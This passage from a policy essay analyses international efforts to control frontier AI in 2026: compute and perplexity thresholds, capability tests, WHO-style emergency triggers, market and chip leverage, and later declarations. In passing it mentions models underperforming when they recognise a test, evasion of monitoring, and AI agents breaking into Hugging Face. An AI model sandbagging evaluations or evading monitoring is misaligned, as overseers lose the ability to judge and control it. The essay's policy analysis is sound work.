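Of these, only training computation has thresholds set in law. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission can designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model does not pose such risk despite exceeding the threshold. California's threshold is 10^26 operations.

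The higher value now looks badly out of date. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier forward, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish also said that relying on that value alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules, though Anthropic can't see how much computation OpenAI uses. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

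*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation. That is probably right for any agreement with a threshold of 10^26 operations. One reply points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded that threshold. But an agreement that covers only a company's largest models would miss others that matter. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help, but many more companies would have to declare their runs, because ten thousand H100 chips could finish a run of that size in 29 days, a tenth of the time that 10^26 takes.

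Company safety frameworks use tests of dangerous abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. These thresholds are much closer to what worries governments than a count of computing operations is. But they are defined in words rather than numbers, so honest experts can disagree about whether a model's help was enough to cross one. A model may also perform below its ability if it recognises the test.

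General benchmarks give a numerical score, but each test eventually becomes too easy. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores much above 93 percent are practically impossible because around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. States that had agreed to meet once a model scored 95 percent would therefore never have met.

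The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into an index without a fixed maximum. But the index's scores can be too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scores 155.1, with a plausible range of 153.0 to 157.2. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 158.6, and its range starts at 156.1. If states had set the threshold at 157, the earlier model might already have crossed it and the later one might not have. Somebody would have to decide, however precisely the treaty defined the threshold.

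### What perplexity measures

The newest candidate is prediction loss. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave that token a probability of 90 percent, and 2.30 if it gave it 10 percent.

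Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A loss of 0.5 gives a perplexity of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and a loss of 0.4 gives e^0.4 ≈ 1.49. For comparison, a model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token is one divided by the perplexity, so it rises from 61 to 67 percent as the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

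OpenAI has published such figures for its own models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.

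The company doesn't say which capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. States could therefore agree on a limit of 0.70 without knowing whether it fell just before a dangerous ability appeared or well after.

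### OpenAI's plan to pace AI by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

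Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this company policy on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers showing they have sufficient safeguards before going past each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

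The education technology writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called Altman and Brockman's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism has some merit, because the proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular value for a limit. Still, it would require a developer that reaches a limit to stop until it can show adequate safeguards, whereas the signatories of the call ask only for a meeting.

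METR soon showed how quickly such limits could come up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and a colleague fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken

0.06 / 0.022 ≈ 2.7 years

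and at the new rate it takes

0.06 / 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years

or less than five months.

The acceleration may partly be OpenAI catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used the improvements it had accumulated. If so, the rate could drop again once those improvements are used up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small. On this evidence, I would not extend the steep line far into 2027. But even a one-off fall takes a model past a threshold, and the states would still have only months to prepare.

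### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The biggest problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) shows the same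 pattern in Anthropic's own models, where three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text with a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be harder to spot. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to one token in every hundred. Its loss on those tokens is 13.8, so the average becomes

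0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.83

and the model appears weaker than the one that produced the mathematics results. Auditors who could read the training code and data would probably notice.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier for alignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, drawing on Anthropic's post, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Once the limit rose, they could use all those improvements at once.

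It is uncertain how much a limit would slow AI down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall. By that estimate, a limit would remove at most about half of the progress, though he doubts that the result applies neatly to closed models. Larsen and colleagues would accept a limit anyway if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because an incomplete standard can be improved later.

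Kaplan's objections to using loss as the only measure are strong, and Pachocki had already written of "other measurements". Kaplan would add the model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For a meeting of states, loss and computation would work best as a trigger for outside tests. Once a model reached a fairly low value, its developer would have to let outsiders test it, and whether ministers needed to meet would depend on the results.

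### A score that moved between two meetings

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, when people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

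If governments had chosen 50 percent in March as the threshold for meeting, it would have seemed far off. The UN's Global Dialogue met in July 2026 and will next meet in May 2027, so a government that relied on the regular calendar would have discussed the result about six months late. Governments that set a threshold therefore also need a way to call a meeting within days.

The same test shows why the rules have to specify the test setup. Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If the threshold had been 80 percent, OpenAI could truthfully have cited the lower score to say that its model was below it, and a worried government could have cited the higher one to say that it was above. Neither score shows that Astra is dangerous, since the test measures how well a model works things out in new surroundings. But a jump of 70 points in eight months would be a very strong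 reason to look more closely.

Public scores also lag behind companies' internal models. Anthropic's loss chart includes three models, from August, September and November, that it had not released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. States that waited for a release would be discussing an older model than the one the company was already using.

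### Developers that judge their own models

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two risk thresholds for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. According to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, the company had already treated that model as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

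The judgement may well be correct. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, applied it in the same month that it sold shares to the public, and stood to lose money if its model met it. Under the call, the same judgement could decide whether dozens of governments meet. A developer that expected its finding to lead to a well-publicised summit would have one more reason to conclude that its model fell just short of the threshold.

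Outsiders have had more information about another Anthropic threshold, for AI research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from a METR report on Anthropic that the company had already crossed it.

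METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputes the cause of the speedup in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just got the same boost a year later.

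Everyone in this dispute seems to be acting in good faith, and more data might not settle it soon. An international threshold would need a person or panel with the authority to decide while experts still disagreed. Outsiders could at least argue about the evidence in this case, because METR had access to the company and published its findings.

### How the World Health Organization calls a meeting

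The World Health Organization (WHO) has a procedure for this kind of uncertainty. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must assess a worrying outbreak within 48 hours. It asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also ask the government to confirm reports from other sources.

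The director-general can then convene an emergency committee of independent experts. The committee advises, but the director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox although most of the committee opposed it. The declaration comes with non-binding recommendations to governments. These lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

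An AI version could use the same short list of questions, since no single number covers both hacking and biology. It could also use the same kind of separate judge. A report from an evaluator or a company employee could start the process, and the government of the country where the developer is based would have a day to respond. Experts could meet online within 48 hours, much sooner than ministers could arrange a meeting.

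The comparison is weaker when it comes to how governments get evidence. Doctors in many countries can find a virus in their own patients, and the WHO procedure begins with a government that knows about the outbreak. For an unreleased model, requiring states to report would also mean requiring companies to inform those states.

### Whether a meeting would change anything

The COVID-19 pandemic supports the case against a meeting without prior commitments. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but was divided, and the director-general declared an emergency only on 30 January. Many governments then did little for weeks, and the independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month. Those governments had a binding treaty, a respected organisation and a clear warning, but none of these obliged them to act.

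Delay could be more harmful in AI. If ministers took two months to arrange a meeting, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall by about 0.026 at the rate METR found, more than it fell in a whole year before 2026. The developer could keep training throughout. A meeting might even do harm if governments postponed their own decisions until afterwards.

The best argument on the other side is that some governments already have the power to act and mainly lack information. The European Commission, for example, can keep a model off the market in an emergency, but it first has to know about the emergency. Governments would also accept a much lower threshold for a meeting than for a ban. If crossing the threshold automatically stopped training, every state with a leading developer would push to set it so high that nobody reached it for years. A threshold that only leads to a meeting can be set low enough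 that states still have time to choose a response.

That argument justifies a meeting only if the people there have something to discuss. States could agree beforehand that the developer must hand over its test results, admit outside evaluators and delay wider use of the model for up to 30 days, while leaving their response open. The health regulations similarly make reporting binding and the recommendations that follow voluntary. A month's delay would irritate a developer, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's November plan.

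## Whether the call can work without the United States and China

OpenAI's agents would probably still have broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 even if all 20 countries on the first list had met every demand in the call a year early. OpenAI is an American company, and most of the agents ran on a model that it never meant to release. None of the 20 governments could have ordered OpenAI to test that model first or to let inspectors watch.

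The call is not binding, and the United States and China, the governments with the most power over frontier developers, did not sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are Chinese. The signatory countries have smaller developers, such as Cohere in Canada, Black Forest Labs in Germany and, since France joined, Mistral. Restraint by these companies would hardly slow frontier development. It could leave them further behind, so that more of the most advanced AI would come from the United States and China.

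Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that when NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he began with "Nei, det kan du si", roughly "Well, you may ask". He defended the appeal by saying that a few companies in a few countries do the leading research. That is a good reason to try, but the attempt may fail because the same concentration puts the companies outside the signatories' control.

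The absence of the United States and China hurts some demands much more than others. The signatories don't ask for a slowdown. Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful one would need well-funded labs in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Kenya and Singapore can agree on how to run a test, and share what they learn from it, without Washington's permission. But nobody can verify the largest training runs, or hold a useful meeting about a capability threshold, without the countries where those runs take place.

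### The governments that stayed out

The day after the release, Donald Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as quoted by Kovac (2026) in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. He compared people who warn about AI to those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. He also said that whoever masters the technology first wins. If he believes that, better wording would not have persuaded him to sign, because any shared limit could make the United States lose its lead.

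Trump doesn't reject all control of AI, though. In the same speech he promised that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that earlier that month he had called the existential threat a "hoax" and written that AI needed no safeguard except a "high IQ" president, but had also boasted of his government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. His main objection is to foreigners having a say. His vice president, JD Vance, had made a different argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", according to RTÉ. Light rules from abroad might satisfy Vance's objection, but they would not satisfy Trump's.

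The United States might still deal with China directly. By 28 September the two countries had set up a channel between their governments, the China-US AI Dialogue, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had predicted that fear of catastrophe would put AI at the top of the agenda when the two presidents met. Such talks could do more about the largest training runs than the call can, but they would exclude the Netherlands and every other country.

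China's best-known criticism of the warnings came a week before the call was released. On 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported. He was responding to Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had asked companies that weekend to slow down. Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security, which was unlikely to persuade Beijing.

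A day later Guo's position sounded quite close to that of the signatories. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he asks for prompt safeguards against AI "getting out of control" and says that no single country or company can find effective solutions alone. He also supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China on 28 September as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. The signatories address their third demand to UN members, so China could accept much of it without changing its stated policy. China has not said why it didn't sign, and it is unclear whether anyone asked it to.

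Countries could agree on the word "control" but mean different things by it. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security listed six main risks of AI in September 2026, including a threat to the security of the political regime. A government worried about that could count censoring a chatbot as keeping AI under human control.

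American critics also doubt that China would keep its word. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for an American security think tank, argue that China has a long record of escaping the costs of regulation, so international rules would mostly hold back the United States. This is a serious argument against an exchange of promises, but a much weaker one against an agreement under which inspectors count chips in both countries.

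*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 September Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to reach a global agreement. The G20 brings together the largest economies, including the United States and China. Burnham also said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026). Britain may not have signed the call because a mediator has some reason to avoid signing a text that one side has just rejected. But it can't have objected strongly to the contents, because seven weeks later it signed a declaration in Paris that praises the call.

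Japan signed the same declaration, so it probably didn't object in principle either. The initiators had only about five days to collect names and may have run out of time. India's absence is harder to explain. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) describes developing countries that hope AI will let them skip whole stages of development, and mentions a passage on AI in a declaration by the BRICS group, to which India belongs. But South Africa and the United Arab Emirates also belong to BRICS, and both signed the call. Neither Japan nor India is known to have given a reason. None of the five main absentees was on the changed list of 24 September, and none was known to have signed by early December.

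The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had all signed an earlier declaration, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU said that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. That declaration didn't stop the incidents of 2026. American and Chinese signatures on the call would have been welcome, but a statement this general could have failed even with them.

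### The pull of the European market

Many of the signatories can decide what OpenAI sells to their citizens, though they can't give orders to the company in California. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wants every country to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The EU comes closest to having this power, since the Commission can keep a model off the market in an emergency.

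A developer that earns €40 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, would earn €8 billion a year there, or about €670 million a month. Outside evaluation at €10 million a model would be a minor expense. Even a two-month delay in the EU would cost about €1.3 billion, much less than leaving. The company will object but comply, and may well run the same tests for its other customers because maintaining two versions of a model is inconvenient.

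This works only for models that somebody wants to sell in Europe. It does little about a prototype that a company uses internally, like the main model in the July attack. It also does little about a Chinese developer that has no European revenue and publishes its weights, since the Commission can fine the company but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It fails when the US government forbids the sale, as the Dutch found in June. Risse, a Harvard scholar, describes the general weakness as regulating systems that the regulator "does not build and cannot fully steer".

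Denying market access also hurts the country that does it. If the Commission banned the three best models on the same day, European hospitals and software firms would lose them immediately, and most of the substitutes would be American or Chinese. The threat is believable against one company with a bad record, because customers can switch to a rival, but barely believable against all the leading developers together. Market access is still the most useful pressure the signatories have for getting models tested before release, and the EU's rules already apply it.

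### Dutch chipmaking machines

The Netherlands has leverage that the other signatories lack. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's AI chips. ASML needs a Dutch export licence to sell these machines outside the EU, and the government has refused one for China for years. Since 2023, the government has also required a licence for the more advanced machines of the previous generation. Japan controls exports of related equipment from its own manufacturers.

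The Dutch government has already used most of this pressure on China, at the United States' urging and for military reasons. It could also threaten to withhold the older machines and their maintenance, or offer to relax the controls if China accepted inspections. But the threat would give China another reason to build its own machines. Relaxing the controls would help China make better chips, and the United States would oppose that.

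The Dutch government would find it even harder to put pressure on the United States. It would have to stop ASML from selling machines to TSMC or Intel until American developers accepted outside tests. This would punish chipmakers for something AI companies do and hurt everyone who buys chips, including Europeans. Washington could also retaliate against ASML directly, because the machines need a light source that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego.

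The effect would also come too slowly. A new machine takes many months to install and bring into full production, and the machines already in factories would keep making chips. Developers would keep using the chips they already own for years. A refusal in December 2026 might not noticeably reduce the supply of AI chips before 2028, while OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every few months.

The Dutch have recently faced retaliation. In September 2025 the government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they would run out of simple chips. The government suspended its order in November. A dispute over machines that cost well over €100 million would be much worse than this one, which involved products that cost a few cents each.

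A government can also offer trade in return for cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes an American "strategy of leverage" that would trade AI exports for concessions, and notes that its supporters included promoters of international safety standards. The United States has far more to offer than the Netherlands, but Trump does not want to use it to get global rules. The machines help the Dutch most by giving others a reason to consult the Netherlands. The Netherlands could bring up chip tracking in Pax Silica, the American-led partnership it has joined. No Dutch minister is known to have linked the machines to the call.

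### From promises to law

Voluntary promises about AI have turned into law quite quickly before. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure and manage the worst risks of their models. Sixteen months later, in September 2025, California legally required large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The promises probably made the law easier to pass, because the leading companies could hardly argue that writing a framework was an impossible burden when they had already written one.

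The example is encouraging for the signatories because it happened in a US state legislature, where the president has no veto. California or New York can still impose a demand on OpenAI that Trump rejects. But the lawmakers who turned the promise into law had power over the companies. If Norway or Kenya made the call law, frontier AI development would change very little.

Norway has also built a coalition without the great powers before. In February 2007, when Støre was foreign minister, 46 states meeting in Oslo agreed to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. The treaty opened for signature in December 2008 and took effect in 2010. The United States, China and Russia never joined. The members destroyed their own stocks, but the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Russia has used them there on a large scale.

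Each country that joins a weapons ban helps by giving up the weapon, but the call's signatories have almost no frontier models to give up. The number of signatories therefore matters less than what each new country contributes. Britain would bring an experienced testing institute and the headquarters of Google DeepMind, and Japan would bring control over chipmaking equipment. Ten more countries without a developer, a testing institute or a supplier would make the statement look better but add little force.

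Such coalitions can also weaken when members feel threatened by a country outside them. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which signed the call, left the treaty against landmines in the winter of 2025 to 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. If the signatories one day had frontier models of their own, they would be similarly tempted to abandon the limits if China or the United States ignored them.

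### Too weak for some, too much for others

Aguirre's Future of Life Institute welcomed the attention to AI at the UN but found the demands too weak. In his statement of 24 September, Aguirre asked for "practical solutions" and said companies should need a licence both to develop a system and to release one. Only a country with a developer can enforce a development licence, so his proposal depends more on the United States and China than the call does.

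Four days later, the institute's policy director responded to the call by name. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) describes the proposed institution and the companies' offer of on-site inspectors as "excellent first steps". He says heads of state have now recognised "for the first time" that companies can't manage the risks alone, which is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley declaration. His demands are more specific than those in the call. He wants countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, and he opposes any "liability shield" against claims for damage.

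Brakel's most useful proposal is more investment in hardware verification, the technology for checking what chips are doing, so that the United States and China could one day make a deal. The signatories can fund this without anyone's permission, and it depends less than the critics' other suggestions on the countries that did not join. If the two governments ever want an agreement, they will need verification methods that neither controls, and engineers in Eindhoven or Singapore could have them ready.

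Other critics fear that rules would entrench the leading companies, and Scientific American notes that Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after it filed confidentially to sell shares. The costs do favour large companies. A €2 million evaluation takes 0.01 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns €20 billion a year, but 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns €20 million. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by exempting small developers. California, for example, exempts them from its stricter duties. The signatories do not define "frontier AI models", so they leave others to decide whether to exempt small developers.

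At the UN, Emmanuel Macron offered a different remedy for concentration. He said nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. This would give the coalition its own model to test and, if necessary, hold back. It would also add another frontier model whose weights anyone could download.

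The signatories should give a better answer to Trump's complaint that rules would "stifle growth". Amodei told the Security Council about a molecular machine, announced by Anthropic, that might lead to a new way of editing genes. If a month of testing delays a model that helps with such work, some patients will wait a month longer for treatment. The delay affects only people who are waiting for the release, since a company can usually keep using its own model for research during the tests. A rule that also covered internal deployment would close a dangerous gap, but it would delay the company's own research too.

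### What had followed by early December

| Step in 2026 | Demand it advances | Credit to the call |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council briefing, 23 September | The second and third, but only as proposals | None known |
| Norway's plans for 2027, announced 6 November | None specifically so far | Yes |
| Paris Call, 9 November | The first and second | Yes, by name |
| Guterres's request, 23 November | The third | None known |
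| Britain's plan for the G20, set out on 30 November | The first and second | None known |

France organised the Security Council session and had pressed for it before the call came out, so the call didn't cause it. The speakers asked for several of the same things. Xinhua reports that Yoshua Bengio, like the signatories, asked for shared reporting of AI incidents, and also for a common definition of them, which the call lacks. Altman asked for fast reporting too, and for secure channels through which governments and operators of vital infrastructure could warn each other of new weaknesses. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. The Council had also invited DeepSeek and Moonshot, but on the day of the session it was still unclear whether they would come. The briefing places no obligations on anyone, and the United States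 and China can each veto any stronger measure by the Council.

The Paris Call is the clearest sign that the September statement had some effect. The French presidency published it on 9 November as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published the same text a day later as the Paris Declaration. Its signatories name the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for their own, along with the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting in Evian and the Security Council session.

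The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while The Next Web counted six countries and ten companies. The countries on the government's list are the Netherlands, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Bahrain's signature makes it less likely that the country had left the September list out of disagreement.

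Only five of the 20 countries that first signed the call also signed in Paris. Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among those that did not, so the coalition lost breadth, though it gained two of the main absentees. Britain's signature is a change of policy, since in February 2025 it had joined the United States in refusing to sign an earlier declaration, according to The Journal's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on 'ethical' AI*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the US government did not. This weakens the claim that nothing can reach American companies without that government, at least for measures they are willing to take.

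The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They added that this should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could reasonably claim that it already complies. They went further on stopping a model, which the September signatories had left out of their demands, by committing to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. As the July attack showed, such a mechanism helps only with good monitoring, and the text is vaguer about monitoring.

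The Paris signatories also agree to publish the harmless parts of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing methods. They see value in classifying incidents in the same way, and the governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. These steps advance the second demand, but the signatories do almost nothing for the third. They call for immediate results on verification, but propose no institution or thresholds and would only explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

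The governments set no deadlines for any of it. A company could sign on 9 November and publish its first evaluation in 2029 without breaking its commitment. Brakel would also worry about the passage on damage, in which the governments say they want clear legal responsibility for large-scale harm, partly to protect victims and partly to give companies "legal certainty". A parliament could use those words to justify either strict liability or a limit on liability.

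On 23 November António Guterres did set a deadline, asking countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He had made much the same request on 22 September without a deadline, comparing it to how Cold War rivals managed the danger of nuclear weapons. The request fits the third demand and is firmer than "explore". But Guterres can't compel member states to act, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

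The year would end four days before the G20 summit in Manchester, which Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026) dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham told members of parliament on 30 November that AI might outpace human control, and that there was evidence it had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

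Burnham wants nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", in the words of the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This is very close to the call's central sentence, but Byrne, who questioned him, traces many of his principles to a parliamentary committee's report rather than to the call. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain would give this agreement priority over a dedicated AI law. If the talks fail, Britain could therefore have neither the agreement nor the law at the end of 2027.

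The G20 decides by consensus, so either Trump or Xi could block the compact alone. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico, also lists internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Six of the G20's 19 member countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) had signed the call by 24 September. They can support Burnham, but a text that all 19 could accept would probably be weaker than the Paris text.

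Norway's follow-up is more modest. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that in October the government began work on an AI safety strategy and said it would use the advice it collected to follow up the call. On 6 November, Micaelsen announced in Copenhagen that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's first priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digitalisation in 2027. *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) reports that his ministry presents this as follow-up to the call, but the article mentions no budget, joint institute or shared reporting system.

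At the same meeting, the Nordic and Baltic ministers declared that their region relies too heavily on a few providers of digital services. The same worry had dominated the Dutch debate since June. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries were on the first list of signatories. Sweden and Lithuania were not, and Norway, as chair, could start by asking them to sign.
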